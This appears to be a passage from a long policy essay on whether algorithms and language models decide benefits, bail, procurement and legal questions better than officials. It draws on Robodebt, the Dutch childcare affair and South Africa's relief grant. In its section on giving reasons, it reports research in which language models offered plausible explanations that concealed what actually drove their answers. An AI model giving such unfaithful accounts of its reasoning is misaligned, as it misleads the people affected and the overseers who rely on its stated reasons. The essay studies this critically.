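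Automation also made the mistake much bigger. As BTW Media writes, it made an unresolved legal premise "repeatable". At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to get through the 866,857 mismatches. The new system sent out as many notices in a week as officers had examined cases in a year. Officers working by hand would have caused much less harm before a newspaper or a court noticed the mistake.

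The word "unlawful" also makes the problem sound narrower than it was. If parliament had passed a law allowing the department to use averages for past years, the scheme would have been legal but would still have failed premise 3. The woman who lost her job would have had the same bill for the same imaginary income, and the people who had moved house would still have missed their letters.

The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks automated debt recovery must always go wrong. A program could compare the records, ask employers for fortnightly pay figures, raise a debt only where those figures supported it, and pass difficult cases to an officer. But the reply does little to defend the savings Robodebt promised, because they depended on not collecting this evidence. A lawful scheme would have had to pay to collect it, and would have found fewer and smaller debts. Nobody knows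 how many of the debts people repaid would have been worth the cost of recovering once the payslips arrived. The commission recommended that departments proposing such schemes document the assumptions behind their forecasts and give them to the finance department, which could test them before anyone received a letter.

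## Whether machines decide more accurately and fairly than people

Robodebt's software calculated people's earnings less accurately than the officers it replaced, but it only divided a yearly figure into equal parts. A machine is more likely to decide at least as well as a person when it uses a formula fitted to thousands of past cases. Psychologists have been comparing such formulas with experts for more than seventy years, and the experts have rarely done better.

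### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In almost all of them the rule did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such studies and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

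The experts did relatively worse when they had interview material to go on. This counts against the view that an officer will decide better because she has spoken to the claimant. But learning a fact that isn't in the file is different from forming an impression of somebody. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we have just heard that he has broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. The claimant's hospital stay is a similar exception, though Meehl later warned that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions.

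People are also inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average prison term was 7 years, and the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave for the same case would differ by 3.8 years on average. A formula gives the same file the same answer every time. This consistency probably explains much of the formulas' success, because a rule that always weighs the facts roughly right can beat an expert whose judgment is sometimes better but varies from day to day.

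### The bail study

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is about bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers had a fairly clear target to predict.

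Researchers trained a model on one part of the records and tested it on another. The model used the defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, but not their race. The researchers estimated that it could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. They also estimated that it could do this while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. The judges did badly with the riskiest 1% of defendants, releasing nearly half of them, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

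Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if a judge had released them. If researchers assume that they would have behaved like released people with similar records, they could overrate the model, because a judge may have noticed things that aren't in the records. For example, a judge may have released a defendant whose family had come to court and jailed another, with a similar record, who was shouting at his lawyer. The jailed defendants would then be riskier than released people with similar records, and a model that released them would look better than it was.

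Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using two facts about the courts. Some judges are more lenient than others, and it is largely chance which judge a defendant comes before. In round, invented numbers, their method works like this:

1. Lenient judges release 90 out of every 100 defendants, so the researchers know how all 90 behaved.
2. Stricter judges release 80 out of every 100 similar defendants.
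3. The model picks out the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90, as if to jail them.
4. The researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released.

The researchers know every outcome in this comparison, and the model's group missed fewer court dates. However, the method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate what would happen if the model released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes. When they assumed that these people were riskier than their records suggested, some of the gain remained. So the study is stronger evidence that judges release the wrong people than that New York could have safely jailed 41.9% fewer people.

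It was also a simulation. In a presentation on bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright points out that studies in which algorithms outperform people don't show what happens when people are still involved. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that releases increased only a little, and that the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The judges could ignore the scores, so this is evidence about people and machines deciding together, and doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate.

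Some tools are also much less impressive than the one in the bail study. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted about more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. (Those workers found out after each guess whether they had been right, and Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues reported in 2020 that people do worse without that feedback.)

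Even a good tool may fail on people unlike those it was tested on. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) compares this to a pregnancy test that works on teenagers but might not work as well on middle-aged women. A model trained on arrests in New York City could do worse in a rural county, or in New York ten years later.

### Two meanings of fair

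An accurate tool can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. Suppose a bail model gives every defendant a high or a low score. In each of two groups, 60% of people with high scores would miss a court date if released, and 20% of people with low scores would. A high score therefore means the same thing in both groups, which seems fair.

But suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people in the first group have high scores and only 100 out of 1,000 in the second. In the first group, 600 people would turn up to court, and 200 of them have high scores. In the second, 760 would turn up, and 40 of them have high scores. So someone who would turn up has a one in three chance of a high score in the first group and a one in nineteen chance in the second, which seems very unfair.

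When one group misses court more often than another and predictions are imperfect, a score that means the same for both groups will generally lead to more mistakes about the reliable members of one of them. No choice of threshold removes this conflict between two kinds of fairness. Judges face it too, but they can overlook it because they don't write down their scores. A more accurate model reduces the conflict, but someone still has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

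### Language models and judges

Meehl's rules and the bail model each predict a single outcome. A language model can also read a case and write a judgment, so researchers can now compare it with judges on questions of law.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case papers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as did law students who had done the same task. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

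It is hard to say who did better, because the right outcome of that appeal is open to argument. Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a question with a clearer answer: which state's law applies after a road accident? 61 federal judges had already answered it. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade press, gives these results:

| | Legally correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
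| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 only four months apart, so a poor result from one model is weak evidence of how the next will perform. This experiment appears to have no published results for models released in 2026.

Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength rather than carelessness, because a judge applying a flexible standard instead of a strict rule may depart from the usual answer to avoid an unjust result. But this can't be the whole explanation. According to Computertrends, the judges in this experiment didn't favour the more sympathetic party, so sympathy doesn't explain their departures. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner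 gave in April 2026, adds that some judges made factual or legal errors, which can't be defended as flexibility.

Language models have done much worse at longer legal tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. On average the models got 72% of the facts right, but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. One examiner remarked that a model's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model also marked the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. These models are older than GPT-5, and writing a whole judgment is harder than choosing which state's law applies, so the results don't contradict Posner and Saran's. But they suggest that a perfect score on one narrow question is weak evidence that a model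 could do a judge's job.

Some legal questions, such as whether someone behaved reasonably, depend on what ordinary people would think. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 language models with human participants on 25 such judgments and found that the models' answers generally tracked people's. The study tested agreement, so a model that shared a common prejudice would do well on it.

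The best evidence on recruitment comes from *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025). About 70,000 people applied for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. But human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interviews, so the experiment shows that software can be better at gathering information, but not whether it would choose better. Similar experiments with benefits caseworkers seem to be rare, although governments are already automating much of their work.

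### Predicting well and deciding well

Even a perfect prediction can lead to a bad decision. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that this is a common fault of systems that use machine learning to predict what people will do and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for examples and examined eight important ones, including COMPAS. They conclude that the same basic objections apply to all eight and are hard to resolve by changing the design. They therefore argue that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

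One objection is that a model may predict something other than what its operator cares about. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a substitute for how ill she was. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients too low, even though it predicted costs well. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

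The benefit claimant's score of 0.81 has the same fault, because it predicted what the agency would do, not whether she was entitled to the money. If the agency was wrong to refuse earlier claims with late papers, a more accurate model would reproduce those mistakes more closely.

Another objection is that a decision can change the outcome, and a risk score doesn't show by how much. Suppose a court can send reminders to only 100 defendants. In one group, 40% will miss their court date without a reminder and 35% with one. In another group, 30% will miss it without a reminder and 5% with one. A risk score ranks the first group higher, but reminding 100 people in that group would prevent only 5 missed dates, compared with 25 in the second group.

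In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text message reminders reduced missed court dates for minor offences by about a fifth. Many of the people who missed their dates had presumably forgotten them or hadn't understood the summons form. A model that can only recommend jail or release treats a forgetful defendant much like one who plans to flee, because both miss their dates.

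### Do people do any better?

Human decisions share several of these faults. The economist Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, describes a justice system that is inconsistent, makes mistaken predictions and treats some groups worse than others. Missing outcomes also limit what judges can learn from experience, since a judge never finds out whether the people she jailed would have come back to court. Her target may also be wrong. If she releases someone who then commits a murder, she will be in the newspapers, but nobody will write about a harmless man she kept in jail, so she has a reason to jail too many people.

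In his lecture, Posner said that a language model can give plausible legal arguments that aren't the real reasons for its answer. But he also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them. If the model should be disqualified because its stated reasons may not be its real ones, the same objection applies to many judges.

This reply shows that we shouldn't assume a decision is safer just because a human made it. It is weaker against the objection about reminders, because the problem there is the list of options. A judge can at least ask a defendant why he missed his last court date, but the model receives that information only if a designer thought to collect it.

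Greater accuracy would not settle who is entitled to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish how well someone uses power from why she has it. Magistrate Smith may decide on someone's bail, for example, but Joe may not, however good his predictions are. They argue that courts that adopted COMPAS gave the company behind it some influence over who goes to jail, and that this new power needs its own justification no matter how accurate the scores are.

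### When every lender uses the same model

Inconsistency is usually a fault in judges but can be useful among lenders. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an algorithm's arbitrary decisions, such as marking people down because of a quirk in its training data, usually aren't a moral problem if only one company uses it. An applicant loses only one job to one employer's silly rule, and human employers have silly rules too. Arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when many companies use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because the same people are then rejected every time.

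If ten lenders each refuse 30% of applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given applicant is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model and threshold, they refuse the same people, and 300,000 applicants in a million cannot borrow from any of them. Each lender still refuses 30%, so inspecting any one of them would not reveal the difference.

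Real lenders' decisions are never independent, because they all look at income and debts, and some applicants really can't repay. The applicants with a complaint are those who could repay but are refused. Suppose that 80% of applicants would repay, and that each lender refuses everyone who wouldn't and mistakenly refuses one in eight of those who would. Each lender still refuses 30% of applicants in total. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given applicant who would repay is about one in a billion. If they share a model, they all make the same mistakes, and 100,000 of every million applicants could repay a loan but can't get one.

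Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up this pattern by adding some randomness to the decisions. Lenders could also use models from different suppliers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes, and the evidence on language models is mixed. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract for a better offer if the other side would be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. But *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models from different families gave similar answers to its legal questions, while people disagreed with each other much more. Perhaps models agree about what words ordinarily mean and disagree about contested principles, but two studies are too few to tell.

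A benefits claimant can't take her case to a rival agency the way a borrower can go to another lender, so variety among decision-makers never protected her in the same way. At most, she might have found a kinder officer by applying again. That is a poor reason to keep officers inconsistent, because the people who get a kind officer are no more deserving than the rest. For a single agency, consistency is mostly a gain, as long as the agency doesn't use the same model to decide appeals.

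### Prejudice and bribery

Software can be prejudiced, as the hospital program shows, though supporters of automation often say otherwise. They also say that it can't take bribes. Software is, however, easier to test for prejudice than an official is. An auditor can submit the same file a thousand times with only the surname changed and see whether the score changes, whereas an official would soon notice the repeated files. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital program by comparing its scores with how ill patients were, and they showed that predicting a different target greatly reduced it. This required detailed records, which many companies would refuse to hand over.

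In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system, Diella, minister for public contracts. He claimed it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Firstpost reports that the power to award contracts would move from the ministries to Diella step by step.

The problem he wanted to solve is serious. The following month, prosecutors indicted Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku for allegedly manipulating the tender for a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025).

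Software could prevent some kinds of bribery. An official who marks bids by hand can give a friend's company a few extra points for quality, which a program that picks the lowest price can't do. But the program wouldn't stop a corrupt official from writing the requirements so that only one company meets them, telling that company what its rivals have bid, or agreeing to pay it more once the contract is signed. And anyone who can alter the program can favour a company in every tender at once, which no single official could do by marking bids.

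Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and oversees Diella, the country's AI minister. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. If the accusations are true, the government entrusted a system meant to prevent tender rigging to an agency whose managers were rigging tenders.

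It is unclear whether Diella has ever awarded a contract. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into public procurement, which suggests that AI played little part in procurement when the notice appeared. So Albania hasn't yet tested whether software awards contracts more honestly than officials do.

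Some evidence supports a more modest reform. Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when parts of India and Indonesia moved bidding for public works online. Governments didn't pay lower prices, but the quality of the work improved, and companies from outside the region won more often. This was probably because more companies could find out about a contract and bid for it without going through a local official, and neither of those changes requires software to choose the winner.

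Albania's plans have since moved partway towards this kind of openness. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. He also said losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This would make it much harder to hide a rigged award, but a bidder who finds one will still need an honest official with the power to cancel it.

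## What a person contributes to a decision about another person

An honest official who cancels a rigged contract does something that a test of accuracy wouldn't measure. The fourth premise of the efficiency argument is that nothing else of value is lost when a machine replaces the human. That premise is false if officials do anything worthwhile besides reaching the right answer.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), think that the usual comparison of people and machines hides what a person contributes, because the machine does a different job. They agree with supporters of automation that people are biased, slow and inconsistent, but not that a machine would do the same job without those faults. The machine works with facts that have been quantified, so those facts gain weight over others that may matter more. A model can estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend,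 for example, but it can't determine how much that risk should add to his sentence. A judge given the estimate may worry about its accuracy and never consider how much the risk should count.

The officer who rang the claimant about her late payslips found out about the hospital stay, listened to her, and made an exception. The officer was answerable to a manager for that decision, and might one day have to claim a benefit herself. A program that compares two dates provides none of these things. But most of them required discretion, and Dutch grants officials also used discretion when they gave girls less than boys.

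### Noticing what the record leaves out

Whoever designs a form has to guess which facts will matter, and nobody guesses them all. An officer can see that a fact matters when she hears it, even if nobody thought to ask for it. Solove and Matsumi quote an earlier book by Solove, in which he complains that databases capture "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". The claimant's file shows that her payslips arrived on the 20th, but the reason is in the hospital's files.

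People also notice things that ought not to matter. On the telephone, the officer hears the claimant's accent as well as her explanation. The Dutch official who refused a student a grant after seeing his car had noticed something that wasn't in the record. In the studies comparing experts with formulas, the experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviews to go on. An agency can reduce this danger by making officers write down each fact they rely on. A colleague can then read "discharged from hospital on 19 March" and judge whether it excuses the delay. An officer who dislikes a claimant's accent won't write that down, but she will have to record some other fact to support her decision.

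Software has come closer to making this contribution than any other, now that a language model can find the hospital stay in the claimant's account. The model could also contact everyone whose papers are late, which an officer with ninety files can't do. Neither will reach a woman who is too ill to answer, but an officer might think it odd that someone who had always replied on time had suddenly stopped. An agency could build that check into its software too, if it wanted to treat silence as a reason to ask again rather than to close the claim.

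### Making an exception

The officer's knowledge of the hospital stay helps the claimant only if the officer may act on it. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, uses the term *individual justice* for the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A trained model can't do this because it works by generalising from earlier cases. The claimant's score of 0.81 describes people whose papers looked like hers. With more data, the model could compare her with a smaller group, such as late claimants who had been in hospital, but her score would still be based on a group. Binns therefore argues that individual justice needs human judgement.

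But officers generalise too. The one who accepted the discharge letter presumably did so because such letters are usually genuine. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that decisions about people always rest on generalisations, even when they seem to treat someone as an individual. If he is right, the officer differs from a machine mainly in that she can question the rule. She can ask what the deadline is for, conclude that it is meant to stop people from ignoring the agency, and decline to apply it to a woman who wasn't doing that.

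Favouritism can enter in the same way, even if every exception is justified. Suppose 200 people miss the deadline because they were in hospital. Half have surnames that sound familiar to the officer and half have surnames that sound foreign. She rings 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, and excuses everyone she rings. The other 20 people in the first group and 60 in the second lose their benefit. An auditor who read the 120 files with exceptions would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the people treated unfairly are among those she didn't ring.

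Officials may also use their discretion to override people who are within their rights. The Citizen's *Court backs women's right to choose adoption* reports on two South African women who had decided to place their children for adoption. According to the Women's Legal Centre, social workers who disagreed with the decision delayed the process, pressed the women to consider arrangements they had already rejected, and arranged other care for the children without the women's consent. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled against the government in October 2026, but still left room for social workers' judgement. By the centre's account, the court rejected the argument that a child's ties to relatives must always come first, and required officials to consider each child's circumstances while following the law.

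Solove and Matsumi say that a good decision often needs some consistency and "some swerves for special cases", as in university admissions. They also say that machines struggle when told to be inconsistent, but this claim is somewhat dated. If an agency tells a current language model to excuse late paperwork for good cause, the model will probably excuse someone who was in hospital.

The bigger difficulty is that if a model accepts a bad excuse once, it may accept it from everybody, and claimants will soon learn what to write. An officer who makes the same mistake affects only one claim. The agency therefore has a sound reason to give software less freedom than it gives officers, even if the software's judgement is just as good. It will probably allow only the exceptions on a list, which may not include the next claimant's reason.

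### Hearing the claimant and giving reasons

In American law, an agency that takes away someone's benefit owes her due process, including notice of what it is doing and an opportunity to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argues that automated systems weaken both. A letter that says "noncompliance" doesn't tell the claimant which document the agency lacked, so she can't prepare an answer. If she gets a hearing, the official in charge tends to presume the computer is right.

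Citron thinks automation also bypasses public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and lets people comment on it. Programmers change rules when they turn them into code, as the designers of the Dutch grants system did with travel expenses, and the public never sees the code. She reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system.

Citron also found a flaw in how American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how far a further safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost, but a court that weighs one case at a time misses what the same mistake has cost other people. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find an error in the code that has cost one claimant $1,500. The expert isn't worth paying for her case alone. But if the error has cost 2,000 people that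 much, they have lost $3 million in total, and the expert would only have to find it once. Citron proposes, among other remedies, that the program keep a record of every rule it applies to a case and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on its output.

People also value a hearing for its own sake. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others has found that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the authority listened to them. This is partly a reason for suspicion, because an agency could listen politely just to make people accept bad decisions. A claimant may feel better after telling her story to a clerk who can't help her, but she still has no money for the rent.

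She could talk to a language model at midnight, in her own language, for as long as she liked. It could also write her a page of reasons where a busy officer would write a line. But a stated reason may not be the actual basis for the decision.

An agency can check whether the reason it gives for a refusal is the real one by changing one fact in the file, much as an auditor checks for prejudice. If the agency's letter gives late payslips as the reason a model rejected a claim, but the model still rejects it when the file is changed to show that they arrived on time, lateness can't have decided the case.

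Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a similar test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A, which made two language models more likely to choose A for the next question. The models almost never mentioned this pattern in their explanations, and instead gave plausible arguments for A even when it was wrong. Both models are old now, and newer ones may write more fluent explanations, but fluency isn't evidence that an explanation is true.

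Officers also give false reasons, sometimes without realising it, and are harder to test. The program that compares two dates is the easiest to check, because it can base its decision only on the date. An agency could make the decision with a simple rule like this and use a language model only to explain the decision from a record of the rules applied.

Even a reason somebody thinks up afterwards can be useful if the agency has to stand by it. Once the agency tells the claimant that lateness was the problem, she can reply with the discharge letter. If it then refuses her for another reason, she can ask why it didn't give that reason before.

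### Answering for the outcome

If the claimant loses her flat because the agency closed her claim, she will want to know who is responsible. If an officer closed it, the officer's name is on the file. A manager can ask the officer to explain, a court can call her as a witness, and she may lie awake thinking about it. Knowing this gives the officer a reason to telephone before closing the claim. A program, even one that can write a moving apology, has no job to lose and so lacks that reason.

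In practice, though, officials often answer for very little, as when the corruption inquiry into Robodebt ended without a prosecution.

Officers, like judges who set bail, also tend to be blamed for only one kind of mistake. An auditor may trace a fraudulent payment to the officer who made it, but an honest claimant whom the officer refused may just give up. Holding officers accountable protects claimants only if the agency looks for wrongful refusals as hard as it looks for wrongful payments.

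An agency that uses software can make a manager answer for it. This may even be fairer than blaming a clerk, because the manager can change the program. But he answers for its overall error rate. If the program wrongly refuses 2% of a million claimants, down from 3% last year, he can report a good year without having heard of the woman in hospital. She wants somebody to look at her file and say that the agency was wrong to close it, and nobody will have that job unless the agency appoints someone.

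### Living under the same decisions

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgement themselves. They call this *role-reversibility*, and their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts somebody this year could be on trial next year, with people like her deciding the verdict. This gives her reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and it means that the public is ruling itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it also has robot defendants, and they think role-reversibility is a reason to keep human judges in some areas even if machines get better by every measurable standard.

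A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The claimant in hospital doesn't strictly need mercy, because the rules excuse lateness for good cause and she has good cause. Someone who had just forgotten the deadline would need it. An agency could program its software to excuse everyone the first time they forget, but claimants would then be entitled to this, so it would be a lenient rule rather than mercy. If mercy means sparing someone who has no right to be spared, the article is probably correct that no rule can provide it. It is less clear that a benefits agency should show mercy, because whether a forgetful claimant receives it may depend on the officer's mood.

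Many officials are unlikely ever to face the kind of decision they make about others. A judge who sets bail will probably never need it, though jurors come from the same public as defendants. But a finance minister who approves software for checking tax returns will have the same software check his own.

Having been through the same troubles as someone else doesn't reliably make a person sympathetic either. In experiments by Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren (2015), people who had already come through a hardship judged others more harshly for failing to cope with it than people who had never faced it did. An officer who once raised two children on benefits may have little patience with a claimant who can't send in her payslips on time.

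Almost by definition, no machine can supply role-reversibility, the possibility that the decision-maker could one day be in the other person's position. How much this matters depends on the decision. Sending someone to prison condemns him in the name of the public, and it seems important that members of the public do it. Working out a childcare payment condemns nobody, and most parents would probably accept losing an officer who might one day need the payment herself if the money arrived on time and in full.

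### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the exact amount later. Over the years that followed, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded sums that they couldn't possibly repay. People often cite the affair as an example of what happens when an algorithm decides, but the algorithm's part was narrower than that. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the tax office introduced in 2013:

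1. The model learned from past applications and gave each new one a score for the risk that it was incorrect.
2. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who checked them by hand.
3. The official received no information about why a score was high.

For part of this time, the score took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so officials were more likely to check foreign parents' papers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data.

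The model didn't find anyone guilty of fraud or calculate what anyone owed, and it picked out only some of the victims. In 2014 fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and officials stopped payments to more than 200 families who used it before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong.

The worst harm came after an official had opened the file. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, the office demanded the entire year's benefit back. For example, a mother might have had childcare costs of €12,000 for the year, with €10,000 covered by the benefit and €2,000 left for her to pay. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,500, the documented payments came to €11,500, or about 96% of the bill. A proportional rule would have let her keep 96% of her benefit and repay about €417, but the office would have demanded all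 €10,000.

An official who thought this absurd could do little about it. The law had no hardship clause for such cases, the office's own practice was strict, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. A mother could talk to a person who understood exactly what had happened and even sympathised, but her debt would stay the same. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation and held that the tax office could take proportion into account, which required no change to the law itself or to the software.

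*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the next month.

The officials had plenty of discretion in choosing whom to suspect, which they used against whole groups of parents, but almost none in deciding what should happen to a parent who had made a small mistake. An agency that wants to protect people should probably have strict rules about whom it may investigate and some freedom to be lenient afterwards.

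### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, software did decide who got the money. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It is now worth R370 a month. A think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a campaign called #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. The judgment by Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes how the state vetted people:

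1. An applicant filled in a form online. She couldn't apply at an office, as applicants for other grants could.
2. The form asked how she usually got by and how much money she had received in the past month, including gifts.
3. Software looked her up in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of income or other support.
4. Another check asked her bank whether more than R624 had come into her account that month. If the bank and the databases disagreed, the bank's answer prevailed.

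The databases often still listed people who had stopped studying or lost their jobs. The campaigners cited a 2021 research report that found the unemployment data were more than a year old and estimated that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35%.

The bank check had a different fault. It counted every deposit as income. If a woman's sister sent her R700 to buy shoes for the sister's children, the woman was over the limit. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on another person's behalf. Some families also share a single account.

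A rejected applicant had 90 days to appeal, again online, to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. She couldn't submit any evidence or information that she hadn't given in her application, and the application form had space only for answers to its questions. The woman with the shoe money therefore couldn't explain the deposit at either stage. The tribunal's members were human, but they had no more information than the software did. Roberts (2026) reports the campaigners' figure that 99% of appeals failed, which isn't very surprising given that the tribunal couldn't hear new evidence.

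It is hard to say how many people the software wrongly excluded. Gaffley links the digital process to a steep fall in recipients, and approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the government issued new regulations. But Twala notes that those regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so part of the fall would have happened with any method of checking.

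In January 2025 Twala ruled for the campaigners on most points. He held that people must be able to apply at the agency's offices as well as online. He struck down the regulations that authorised the database and bank checks. He defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes the sister's R700. The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow, and he deleted the word "not" from the rule about evidence on appeal so that people may submit new information. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold.

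He allowed the questions on the form because the state needs some way to find out whether a person has an income. He also didn't want officials to decide each case as they saw fit, and objected that the regulations gave them "unfettered discretion" where the two checks conflicted. His orders mostly give applicants clearer definitions and a chance to be heard, whether a person or a machine makes the first decision.

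Twala also concluded that the government was using these barriers to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury denied this. It said that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income available, that a grant this large needs protection against fraud, and that the campaigners' definition of income could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. At the appeal, the government said that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. If the money isn't there, parliament can set a lower limit in public and defend it, rather than save money by excluding whoever happens to have out-of-date records.

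The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that about 8 million people receive the grant, that the government has extended it until March 2028, and that a permanent replacement has to wait for the ruling.

### Losses from automation and losses from rigid rules

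To separate the two kinds of loss, we can imagine a South African clerk in place of the software. She has the same databases and bank figures, must count every deposit as income, and cannot accept explanations. She would refuse almost the same people, including the woman with the shoe money. Dutch parents dealt with officials much like her. A rigid rule can therefore prevent a person from acting on a fact she has noticed, making an exception or giving someone a real hearing. An agency can keep its software and still undo much of this damage by letting people explain themselves, adding a hardship clause and accepting new evidence on appeal.

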